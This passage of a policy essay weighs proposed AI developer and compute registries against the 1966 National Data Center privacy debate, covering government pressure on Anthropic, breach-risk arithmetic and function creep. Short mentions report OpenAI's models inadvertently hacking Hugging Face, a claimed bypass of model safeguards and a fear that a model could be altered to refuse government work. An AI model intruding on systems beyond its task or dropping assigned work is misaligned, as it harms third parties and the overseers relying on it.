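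| EU AI Act, notification | In force | Developers: models above 10^25 operations, within two weeks | European Commission; the public sees a list | Registry of models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk database | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Developers: each high-risk system, before sale | EU database, mostly public | Registry of AI applications |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers: incidents within 15 days. Large developers: risk summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services, closed to public-records requests | No registry |
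| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers: identity and owners. Incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Registry of developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developers: safety frameworks and incident reports | Public and state authorities | No registry of models, runs or chips |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee; sponsor has since revised it | Large developers: identity, owners and contacts, every year | Under Secretary of Commerce; the public sees a list | Registry of developers |
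| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Developers: request for approval, before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Licensing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Companies admit government evaluators before release or internal use | Commerce Department | Government testing, with power to block |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies hire outside auditors by 31 December | Auditors | No registry |

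### A registry of small clusters

Apart from the EU database, every registry in the table would hold records about a few dozen companies at most. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement with a much broader scope. It would register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and monitor those above 10^22.

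At 40% of their rated speed, sixteen chips could reach 10^24 operations in about five years, and 10^22 in less than three weeks. The number looks small because they would need nearly 1,500 years for the run in the worked example. The chip threshold is low because the limit on training is low. If governments want to be sure that nobody crosses 10^24 in secret, they need to know about clusters only a few times larger than 16 chips, since 160 chips could do it in six months.

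Two standard servers hold 16 such chips. University departments, hospitals and small companies own machines like that, and most have no plans to build a frontier model. A registry at this level would have to follow thousands of owners as they bought, sold and moved equipment. The records would still cover machines, not private lives, but many of the people filing them would be ordinary researchers, whose entries would show where they worked and what equipment they had.

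## The argument from concentration of power

The critics of 1966 seldom accused the data center's planners of wanting power. Vance Packard told the House subcommittee that if Big Brother ever came to the United States, he might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". *The Wall Street Journal*, which wanted Congress to kill the plan, did not expect many officials to abuse the center. The critics were worried about what it would make possible, so assurances about motives did not answer them. Their argument has four steps:

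1. Whoever holds joined records about people has power over those people.
2. While the records are scattered among many agencies, no single official can easily use that power.
3. A central store removes this obstacle.
4. A later government can dismantle any safeguard that the store's founders put in place.

If all four are true, a country should not build the store even under a government it trusts. Nobody in 1966 set out the argument in this form. The steps come from different people, some of whom rejected the conclusion.

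Arthur Miller, a law professor, made the case for the first step in *The Atlantic* in November 1967. Ius Mentis' *Pamflet tegen de bewaarplicht, uit 1967(!)* (2008) reprints his warning that a central computer could expose people's finances, associations and health to "government inquisitors". Miller expected technology to erase the distinction between statistical and intelligence systems, so that even a harmless center might become a "foot in the door". The Journal's editorial, which Kraus quotes at length, noted that federal agencies had harassed individuals and businesses even with the files they already had; a center would have given them more information.

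The best official defence of dispersal came later, in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), on the bill that became the Privacy Act. The committee held that dividing executive power among departments by statute made the government more responsive to the public, and that national data banks would tend to defeat this. But it objected to data banks that lacked "certain statutory guarantees", which implies that one with the right guarantees could be acceptable.

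The fourth step comes from Canon Michael Hamilton's cathedral sermon. He wanted the country to go ahead anyway, because refusing would show a loss of faith in the political system's ability to adapt.

The second step was weaker than the critics supposed. While Congress was taking credit for stopping the center, the Army was sending agents into churches and classrooms to take notes on people who disagreed with government policy. It entered the results into at least four computers, sorted by political belief, membership or place of residence, and sent blacklists to federal, state and local agencies with a request for more information. The Army could do this without a central store because it had its own files and other agencies were willing to share information.

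The fourth step also undermines the case for refusing to build a central store. Keeping records apart is itself a safeguard, so a government that can dismantle any safeguard can also build the store that its predecessors refused to build. Refusing does delay such a government, though. In 1967 a would-be tyrant would have had to collect thousands of tapes that the Census Bureau thought mostly impossible to match, and somebody might have noticed. If the center had already been built, the same person would have needed only to change a rule. This weaker version of the argument is sound and is the one worth testing on AI registries.

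### Recording citizens and recording companies

Dossiers gave officials power over people partly because most people would never learn what was in theirs. In the early 1970s, scientists discovered a blacklist at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare only because prominent colleagues kept failing to get seats on advisory boards for which they were well qualified. A frontier developer, by contrast, writes its own registry entry, so it knows what the government has been told. It also has lawyers, and the number of operations used to train a model is unlikely to embarrass anyone.

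A frontier registry would describe at most a few dozen rich companies, whereas the data center would have described millions of people with little power. This difference removes much, but not all, of the force of the first step. The Journal's editorial mentioned harassment of businesses as well as individuals, and a large company can in some ways be easier to hurt than a private citizen, because it depends on contracts, permits and export licences and loses money when a product is late. The government can also reach a company's employees through the company.

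Senator Sam Ervin, who became the leading critic of government data banks in Congress, thought some compulsory records reduce power. For four years his Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights asked federal agencies what files they kept on individuals. In its report, *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), Ervin wrote that 54 agencies had reported 858 data banks with more than 1.25 billion records, and that other agencies had evaded the questions or never replied. He concluded that a voluntary survey was not good enough and that the law should require agencies to report every data bank to Congress and the public.

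Ervin wanted a registry of powerful institutions, open to the people those institutions kept files on. Registries of AI developers are similar in that the developers also know a great deal that outsiders can't check. But most AI registries would inform the government about companies, whereas Ervin's would have informed the public about the government. Whether giving the government this information is dangerous depends on what it can already do to a company that displeases it.

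### Government pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

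Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one designation. According to MeriTalk, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that days before the designation Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with regarding the company as a saboteur.

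A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems. Even a complete victory would not have restored Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, because Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. By June, the Pentagon had already moved about two thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors.

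The second episode began on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a letter that day ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

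The letter told one company that it now needed an export licence. The department regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two novelties in this case: the department treated an AI model itself as something it could control, and remote access to the model as an export. Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

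The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Commerce's letter as noting that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A second letter on 30 June lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the original order and that none had needed to. The 1974 committee had hoped that dividing power among departments would restrain the executive, but it did not do so here because one department had enough authority to act alone.

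Both episodes involve a company that had quarrelled publicly with the administration, so they may not be typical. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why the department singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link with the Pentagon dispute.

Other developers felt milder pressure. On 26 June another company released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had made cooperation voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). By late July, Hess (2026) was still asking in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the arrangement was truly voluntary. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's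 models may not feel free to refuse a request.

### What a registry would have changed

A registry would not have made either action against Anthropic easier. The Pentagon already knew the company as a supplier, and it was public knowledge that Anthropic made Fable 5.

A registry might have helped Anthropic a little. If the government had held comparable test results for every frontier model, a court could have checked the claim that competitors' models found the same vulnerabilities. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, had already sued to overturn the order. But the Commerce Department did not have to compare models or publish its reasons before acting, so the test results would have been useful only after the damage was done.

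Anthropic lacked a fair procedure. The company itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide this by requiring written findings and a hearing. But officials could avoid the new procedure by sending another export-control letter, unless Congress limited that power too.

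A registry could add to the government's leverage in other ways, probably most importantly by giving it advance knowledge. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have made companies report each quarter the training runs they planned for the next six months. Officials could have used those reports to press a company to change or postpone a run before it began. Customers would not have noticed, and the company might have preferred to comply quietly. By contrast, when Anthropic turned off its models in June, the public knew within hours.

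Disputes over filings could also give officials leverage. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, is less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for a company at the bill's $5 billion threshold. The rule that a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current statement is much more threatening. Suppose an official decides that a company has left a 5% owner out of its statement. If the company must switch off its models until the two sides settle the matter, the official has roughly the power that Commerce used in June. An 18-day stoppage would use up a tenth of a model's six-month lead over its rivals. The official has much less power if a filing counts as valid until a court finds otherwise.

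Officials could be stricter with critics than with friends, though this would be harder to hide among ten companies than among ten thousand. Companies would know how the registrar had treated their competitors, especially if the law made the registrar publish each penalty and the reason for it.

The choice of statute also matters. The 2023 reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later proposed to use against Anthropic. The Act's power to demand information is separate from its power to compel supply, but a company filing reports under the Act would have reason to bear in mind that the government can also use it to compel supply.

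### The knowledge that developers keep

Supporters of registries have their best reply to this argument in one of its own premises, the 1966 critics' belief that dispersal limits power. Refusing the data center left records scattered among hundreds of offices, but refusing an AI registry leaves most of the knowledge about the strongest models concentrated in a handful of companies. If the critics were right about dispersal, putting some of this knowledge in a second institution should limit the developers' power.

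The Pentagon dispute shows why a government might worry about the developers' position. Katsas accepted that a supplier might change a system the military relied on. Lin rejected that fear. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national-security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Whichever judge was right, the department was using a product whose workings it could not fully inspect.

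But most of the proposed registries would do little about this. An entry listing a model's owner and training compute would not show whether the model might refuse an order. Officials would learn more from testing the model themselves, which requires access as well as paperwork. Officials can use a registry to find out which models exist and whom to ask about them, but it does not change who controls the models.

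The reply also depends on who can read the registry. Ervin wanted reports to go to Congress and the public. A confidential registry held by one department would end the developers' monopoly on knowledge, but would share that knowledge only with the executive branch, which already has the most power over them. Giving copies to congressional committees or state attorneys general would spread the knowledge more widely but make it somewhat less secure. Hadfield and colleagues had good commercial reasons for proposing a confidential registry, but the argument about dispersal supports a more open one.

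### Incumbents and the right to compute

Another objection concerns power among companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to work on them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would entrench the leading companies, and that society would do better to strengthen its defences against misuse. Such critics found it suspicious that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just recommended a licensing agency to the Senate.

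Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor were attacking licensing, and their objection is weaker against a register open to everyone who files. Part of it still applies, because the fixed cost of paperwork is harder for small developers to bear. Suppose a company needs one full-time employee to keep its filings in order, at $200,000 a year. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI would hardly notice. A university laboratory that had bought 16 advanced chips for around half a million dollars would spend as much on filing in two and a half years as it had on the chips. Thresholds based on spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, answer most of the cost objection by exempting developers that spend little.

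They do not answer the worry that registration will become a mark of approval. If customers could legally use only registered models, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed, cautious buyers might prefer companies with a long record of accepted filings, which a newcomer can't have. The registrar would also depend on the largest developers for advice about what to ask, and they would suggest questions they already knew how to answer.

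The draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drew opposition from industry groups as well as from civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The politics so far do not fit a simple story in which big companies want registration to keep out small ones, though some of the industry's members may still have liked the bill.

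Supporters of "right to compute" laws base their case on the user's freedom. Montana passed the first such law in 2025. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored it, and the Frontier Institute, a Montana free-market think tank, promoted it. The law treats the private ownership and use of computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. Government restrictions on lawful use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test American courts apply to laws limiting speech.

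Zolnikov's law would not block a federal registry, because a state can't overrule a valid federal statute. It is also unclear whether a duty to report a computer restricts its use at all. But the law's test is still sensible to borrow. Under that test, the government must need this record, from this owner, for a purpose important enough to justify requiring it. Whether a registry passes depends greatly on the threshold.

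### Ten firms, sixteen chips and an agency that buys

If the threshold covers only ten firms, the 1966 argument mostly fails. The government already knows all ten, and they can afford to go to court. A basic entry would give officials little that they could not find in the news. The danger comes from requiring firms to report future plans and from letting officials stop work over a disputed filing. Congress could leave out both and still have a registry. A registry of ten firms would probably also pass Zolnikov's test if it collected only the information its purpose required.

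Much of the original argument applies again at the treaty proposal's threshold of 16 advanced chips. Few of the hospitals and university departments above that threshold would have a lawyer who knows export law. If there were 20,000 owners and inspectors made 400 visits a year, the average owner would get one visit every fifty years. Officials would therefore have to choose whom to visit, and a researcher who had criticised the government could never be sure why an inspector had come. Random selection would help, but inspectors would also want to follow up tips.

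American states, however, register hundreds of millions of vehicles, and few drivers regard this as tyranny. A list of machines also reveals much less than the files Miller feared. But vehicle registration supports a system that lets almost everybody drive, while the chip registry would enforce a ban on large training runs, so its justification depends on the ban. Somebody who believes that a secret training run could kill everyone has a compelling reason to record 16 chips, but there is almost no reason to do so for those who reject the ban.

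The hardest case is a registry run by an agency that also buys or builds frontier models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would come close to creating one. Mills reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, so it could test whether they would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic at the time.

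Suppose the Pentagon's negotiators want the right to use a model for all lawful purposes, and the developer refuses. If another part of the same department is deciding how quickly to finish reviewing the developer's next model, the developer will realize that refusing could delay the review, even if nobody threatens it. An agency that built its own models would have another conflict of interest, because it would learn how its competitors worked from a registry that recorded training methods.

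The case for the National Security Agency is that it has expertise, much of it classified, that a new civilian office would take years to acquire. Moving the registry to a civilian department also wouldn't remove the conflict. Commerce sent the June letter, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Energy Department were among the agencies whose orders to stop using Anthropic's products Lin found unlawful. Almost any department that might run a registry is also a customer. A workable rule would have to keep officials who negotiate contracts from seeing the filings and give those who receive the filings no say in what the government buys. The security agency's experts could still test models for a registrar outside the Pentagon, as long as they had no power to delay a release.

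## The argument from breach risk

Barring contract negotiators from the filings would not protect the filings from theft. The critics of 1966 worried about outsiders as well as officials, and one of the five threats Cornelius Gallagher listed was misuse by people with remote access to the data.

Joined records are more useful to an attacker than the same records kept apart, because each makes the others more revealing. If they are kept in a single store, one break-in exposes all of them, and the disclosure can't be undone. A central store might have fewer breaches than scattered offices, but each would be far worse. Whether the store is a bad idea depends on the size of both differences.

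### Baran's testimony and Ruggles's reply

Paul Baran, the RAND engineer whose ideas about networks later went into the internet, told the House subcommittee in July 1966 what safeguards he had in mind. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reprints this part of the hearing record. Baran wanted operators to:

- scramble any communications line that carried potentially embarrassing data;
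- never store files in readable form;
- have outsiders audit the programs at random, in case a programmer had left a "secret door";
- agree on rules for searching across systems before connecting them;
- alert a human when one file drew too many requests, or one source searched too many files;
- record who asked for what, and report suspected misuse.

Security engineers today would recognise every item. Baran wanted enough scrambling to make the eavesdropper's job "so difficult that it isn't worth his time", not unbreakable codes. This standard depends on how difficult an attack is, so it protects the records only until attacks get easier.

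Frank Horton, a New York Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether Congress could require a computer that would release only statistics and be foolproof in protecting information about individuals. Baran replied that "foolproof" was "a rough word". He said operators could perhaps manage it if they knew every question they would ever ask, but otherwise they would have to keep the raw records. A registry meant to support AI rules that nobody has written yet would also have to keep them. Horton concluded that Congress lacked the technical information to protect people in computerised systems, and Baran agreed.

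In the passage that *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* quotes, Baran was discussing many large systems that people could reach remotely, and he was not especially worried about a single building. The following March, in *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, Baran (1967) told a workshop on mental health records that operators would connect their systems to save money and improve performance, and that the first shared systems would lack safeguards to match the sensitivity of their files. His warning also applies to scattered records once somebody connects the computers that hold them.

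Richard Ruggles thought central custody could be an improvement where scattered keepers had been careless. His security argument was reasonable, since one large office can afford specialists and auditors that ten small ones can't. Recent evidence also supports him on the scattered keepers. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Government Accountability Office report from earlier that year in which 13 of 24 major federal agencies reported serious weaknesses in their information-system controls, but a new registry would probably have to be housed in one of those 24 agencies.

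### When one store is safer than ten

Suppose ten offices each hold one set of records. Each office has a 3% chance of a breach in any year, and the loss of one set does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm per year is:

10 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.3

Now suppose a single, better-guarded store holds all ten sets and has a 1% chance of a breach. If harm grows in proportion to the records lost, a breach does 10 units of harm:

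0.01 × 10 = 0.1

On these numbers Ruggles is right, and the central store is three times as safe. But if harm grows with the square of the records lost, a breach does 100 units:

0.01 × 100 = 1.0

Here the critics are right by about the same margin. The central store would have to cut its yearly chance of a breach to 0.3%, a tenth of each office's chance, to match the scattered offices.

The square roughly accounts for matches between records. Ten sets can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. The harm rises about as fast as the number of pairs if a thief profits mainly from comparing sets, but only in proportion to the number of sets if he profits from each one separately.

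Scattering the records also protects them less as the years pass, because thieves keep what they steal. Over ten years, each office in the example has about a 26% chance of at least one breach. If a single thief is behind all the breaches and joins the stolen records, the expected harm under the square rule is about 8.8, compared with about 9.6 for the central store, so scattering has little advantage left. This assumes the records stay useful for years. If they go stale within a few months, the thief has little to join, and scattering works nearly as well in the tenth year as in the first.

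These calculations all assume that the central store replaces the ten offices, which was never the plan. Ruggles's committee asked for copies of the agencies' tapes, and an AI developer will keep its own records after filing them. A second copy, however well guarded, does not make the first safer, so the risks add up. In the example, expected harm rises from 0.3 to 0.4 if harm is proportional to the size of the breach, and to 1.3 if it grows with the square of that size.

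### What a thief would want from a registry

McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that registries can contain two kinds of information that would be damaging if leaked. The first is commercial information about model design, training algorithms and the sources of training data. The second is information that is hazardous in itself, because someone who learned how to train a frontier model might build one without knowing how to do it safely. Shared data could also speed up the race between developers. They propose collecting little information and keeping the registry "pragmatically confidential and secure".

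The proposed registry fields differ greatly in sensitivity. A developer's name, its legal agent and the training compute of its models would be of little use to a thief, and losing ten such entries is about ten times as bad as losing one. In this proportional case, keeping the entries in a single well-run store does no great harm.

The 2023 executive order's reporting requirement covered hardware locations. The site of a very large cluster is hard to keep secret, because 100,000 H100-type chips draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Small clusters are easier to hide and to rob. Under the 16-chip treaty proposal, the registry would hold thousands of addresses, each with expensive, portable equipment. Each address is a separate target for a burglar, so the harm from burglary would be proportional to the number of addresses leaked. A hostile government planning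 sabotage would gain more from the complete list, because only that would show which few sites matter most.

Architecture and training methods are very valuable, but only for a short time. McKernon and colleagues ask only for a high-level description of the architecture, which limits the harm from a leak. The first leak would also do most of the damage. A competitor that had already stolen the best developer's methods would learn less from the other nine, although comparing them might show which techniques they all shared. Harm from this field may well grow more slowly than the number of records. If so, a single store compares even better with scattered ones than it does when harm grows in proportion to the number of records.

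Some evaluation results would be more dangerous in a breach than others. A would-be poisoner would learn very little from a model's score on a biology test, but a full report might describe the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, or a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired. If he had such reports for every frontier model, he could look up which model would help him most. Keeping the full reports together therefore adds to the risk, and it would be safer for the registry to hold only the scores.

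Descriptions of security measures would be worse to leak. Revealing that a company follows a published standard does little harm, but a list of where it falls short would show an attacker where to start. McKernon and colleagues ask for the standards but not for the names of staff with access. The pathogen precedent they cite covers both those names and each laboratory's security measures, so someone is likely to suggest the same for AI.

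Together, those two fields and the address would amount to a plan for stealing the model. A spy would know which building to watch, which alarms to avoid and whom to bribe. An outsider can often find each fact separately, sometimes on professional networking sites, but the joined file saves months of work and reduces the risk of being noticed considerably. This is the square case, and because it arises within a single company's entry, it would help to keep the staff list apart from the security plan, but not to keep each developer's file in a different office.

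A registry does not need to hold the most valuable item, the model's weights, because a registrar can know who trained the model and how it performed without them. The weights are the trained values of the model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 10^12 parameters take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive.

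### What hackers took from federal stores

The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, revealed in 2015 that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, 4.2 million personnel files and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The background records covered debts, drug use, foreign contacts and relatives. According to the House committee that investigated, the intruders used a contractor's login. The agency's director resigned and the government paid for identity protection, but the victims cannot change their fingerprints.

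American officials suspected China of the breach, which China denied. *The Washington Post* reported later that year that the CIA had pulled officers out of Beijing as a precaution. The agency kept its clearance records separately, so a supposed diplomat whose name was missing from the stolen State Department files would stand out. If a file is large enough, people can learn something from the names missing from it.

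The theft from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2016 is a better guide to what might happen to company secrets. Listed companies send their reports to the commission's EDGAR system, and some had uploaded practice filings that contained real earnings figures. Hackers copied these filings and passed them to traders. In a January 2019 complaint, the commission alleged that the group traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The commission had disclosed the breach in September 2017, about a year after it happened.

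A registry of planned training runs would interest the same sort of thief, because news that a large developer had postponed its next model could move share prices. Such secrets last only until the next announcement. The harm also grows roughly in proportion to the number of companies whose records are stolen, since a trader can profit from each company's figures without seeing anyone else's.

The nearest parallel to a full AI registry is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Chemical plants used it to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency what dangerous substances they held, where they were vulnerable and how they protected themselves. They also submitted the names of people with access, to be checked against a terrorist watchlist. In January 2024 an intruder got in through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, days after the agency had issued an emergency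 directive about the company's equipment.

The agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything. It said that the files were encrypted and that he could not get the keys, much as Baran had advised 58 years earlier. Still, it had to warn the plants that someone else might have their security plans. Congress had let the chemical program's legal authority lapse the previous July, so for six months the agency had been keeping sensitive filings that it no longer had the power to collect. Deleting them would have been the surest protection.

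There were several more breaches in the autumn of 2026. In September the criminal gang ShinyHunters said it had taken 2 terabytes of data from the FBI. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) reported that the gang got in through the bureau's job site. *We Hacked the FBI* (Cox, 2026) reported that a sample covering 5,000 alleged agents included names, home addresses, phone numbers and details about spouses. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the data also showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Police arrested several people and the gang never published the files, but former officials warned that it could still sell them or use them against undercover agents. A list of AI staff with access to model weights would be much shorter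 and, for some buyers, more valuable.

In November the FBI began investigating an apparent breach of its National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to look up wanted people and stolen cars. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the bureau's cyber division, told Sabin that the database had kept its information secure for nearly 60 years. It is about as old as the fight over the National Data Center, and it is the best evidence for Ruggles because it is a central store with a great many users that apparently kept thieves out for decades. One breach in 60 years would be a rate of less than 2% a year, close to the 1% in the example. But a rate based on one event is unreliable, and nobody outside the investigation knows yet how much the hackers reached.

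The same month, officials disclosed that hackers had entered a system that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies used to analyse public and commercial data. None of the data was classified, but the Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) notes that such data can be highly revealing when analysts combine it with other collections. A leak from a registry could be revealing in the same way, even if each fact in it looks harmless.

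### Faster hacking and weaker encryption

People familiar with the spy agencies' breach believed that the hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 to help organisations defend themselves. Researchers have since linked Artex to scores of attacks on businesses. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell AI for cyberdefence, so they had an interest in raising the alarm. But NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that intelligence agencies had given the same timescale in a joint statement.

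If AI makes every break-in easier, it raises the chance of a breach for both central and scattered stores. Tripling all the probabilities in the example would leave the comparison between them unchanged. In practice, AI probably raises the risk more for scattered stores. A human team has to choose its targets and may not bother with a small office, but software that can attack a thousand offices overnight can include the small ones. AI can also help defenders, but only if they repair the flaws it finds, and that will happen sooner at a well-staffed store than at a neglected one.

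Encryption can also have weaknesses of its own. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the affected algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

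British officials had already confirmed part of this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The National Security Agency saw no immediate danger either, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

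Improvement matters because a spy can record encrypted filings now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for the threat from quantum computers that also applies here. Let x be the number of years a filing must stay secret, y the years a registrar needs to replace the old encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some filings will become readable while they still need to be secret.

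Suppose replacing the old encryption takes two years, and attackers will be able to break it five years from now. A report on training planned for the next six months is safe, since 0.5 + 2 is less than 5. But a list of staff with access might be useful to a blackmailer for ten years, so an eavesdropper who copied it just before the switch could read it three years later and use it for another seven. The announcement therefore makes little difference to fields that age quickly, such as planned runs and architecture, but a good deal of difference to names, addresses and building layouts.

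Unlike the old federal systems, a new registry could use the newer standards from its first day, so y would be zero. It should still be able to change algorithms quickly, because newer cryptography has been tested for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's researchers used an earlier model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, though no working system was at risk.

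The personnel agency's intruders logged in as a contractor and saw what the contractor could see, so better encryption would not have stopped them. Automated hacking is the more urgent of the two developments for a registry.

### Developers as the softer target

Supporters of registries can reply that a thief would do better to target the developers, which hold all the same information in more detail, along with the model weights. Developers also have thousands of employees and work in a hurry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident is weak evidence about how well the largest developers guard their secrets against foreign spies, but it gives little reason to think the government would be the easier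 target.

The reply is sound within limits. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance per year of losing its secrets, with harm of 1 each time. Without a registry, the expected harm is 1.0 per year. A registry with a 1% annual chance of a breach adds 0.1 if harm is proportional to the number of developers exposed. The registry might even reduce total harm. If officials used the filings to spot weak defences and so reduced each developer's chance to 8%, they would prevent 0.2 units of harm, twice what the registry added.

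If the registry instead holds the fields that are dangerous together, it adds 1.0 under the square rule, which doubles the total. Officials would then have to prevent every theft from every developer to break even. With the registry, a spy could compare the defences of all ten companies by breaking into one network instead of ten.

Officials can get most of the benefit without storing those fields. Inspectors could read the security plan and the staff list at the developer's office and take away only their findings, or the developer could file a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change to the documents. The findings would still need protection, because a thief would look for any note that a company had failed its inspection. But officials could delete the note once the company had fixed the fault.

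## The argument from function creep

Deleting such a note would also protect the company from the officials who hold it, because nobody can find a new use for a deleted record. In 1966 Cornelius Gallagher feared that later officials would find new uses for a well-meant National Data Center, a danger that people now call function creep.

### What counts as creep

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, noticed that his colleagues constantly used the term "function creep" but that nobody had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning its purpose, that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if each step looks like more of the same. It is contestable because people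 who would have objected never got the chance.

A more practical test for a government registry is whether officials use its records for a new purpose without authorisation as strong as the original. Suppose Congress creates a registry of training runs so that safety officials know which models to test. If the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers start receiving copies under an unpublished agreement between two departments, that is function creep. If Congress debates and passes a law giving those lawyers access to future filings, it has changed the law openly, though perhaps unwisely.

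Lowering the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^24 is not creep either, because the purpose stays the same and only the number of filers grows. A large enough drop may change what kind of registry it is, though, as the 16-chip proposal does. An official who sells a filing to a share trader is simply breaking the law, and the remedy is better supervision.

It can be hard to tell function creep from an open change of law. Congress can openly pass a law that applies to records people supplied under an older promise. Even if those people protest about future filings, they can't take back the records the government already has.

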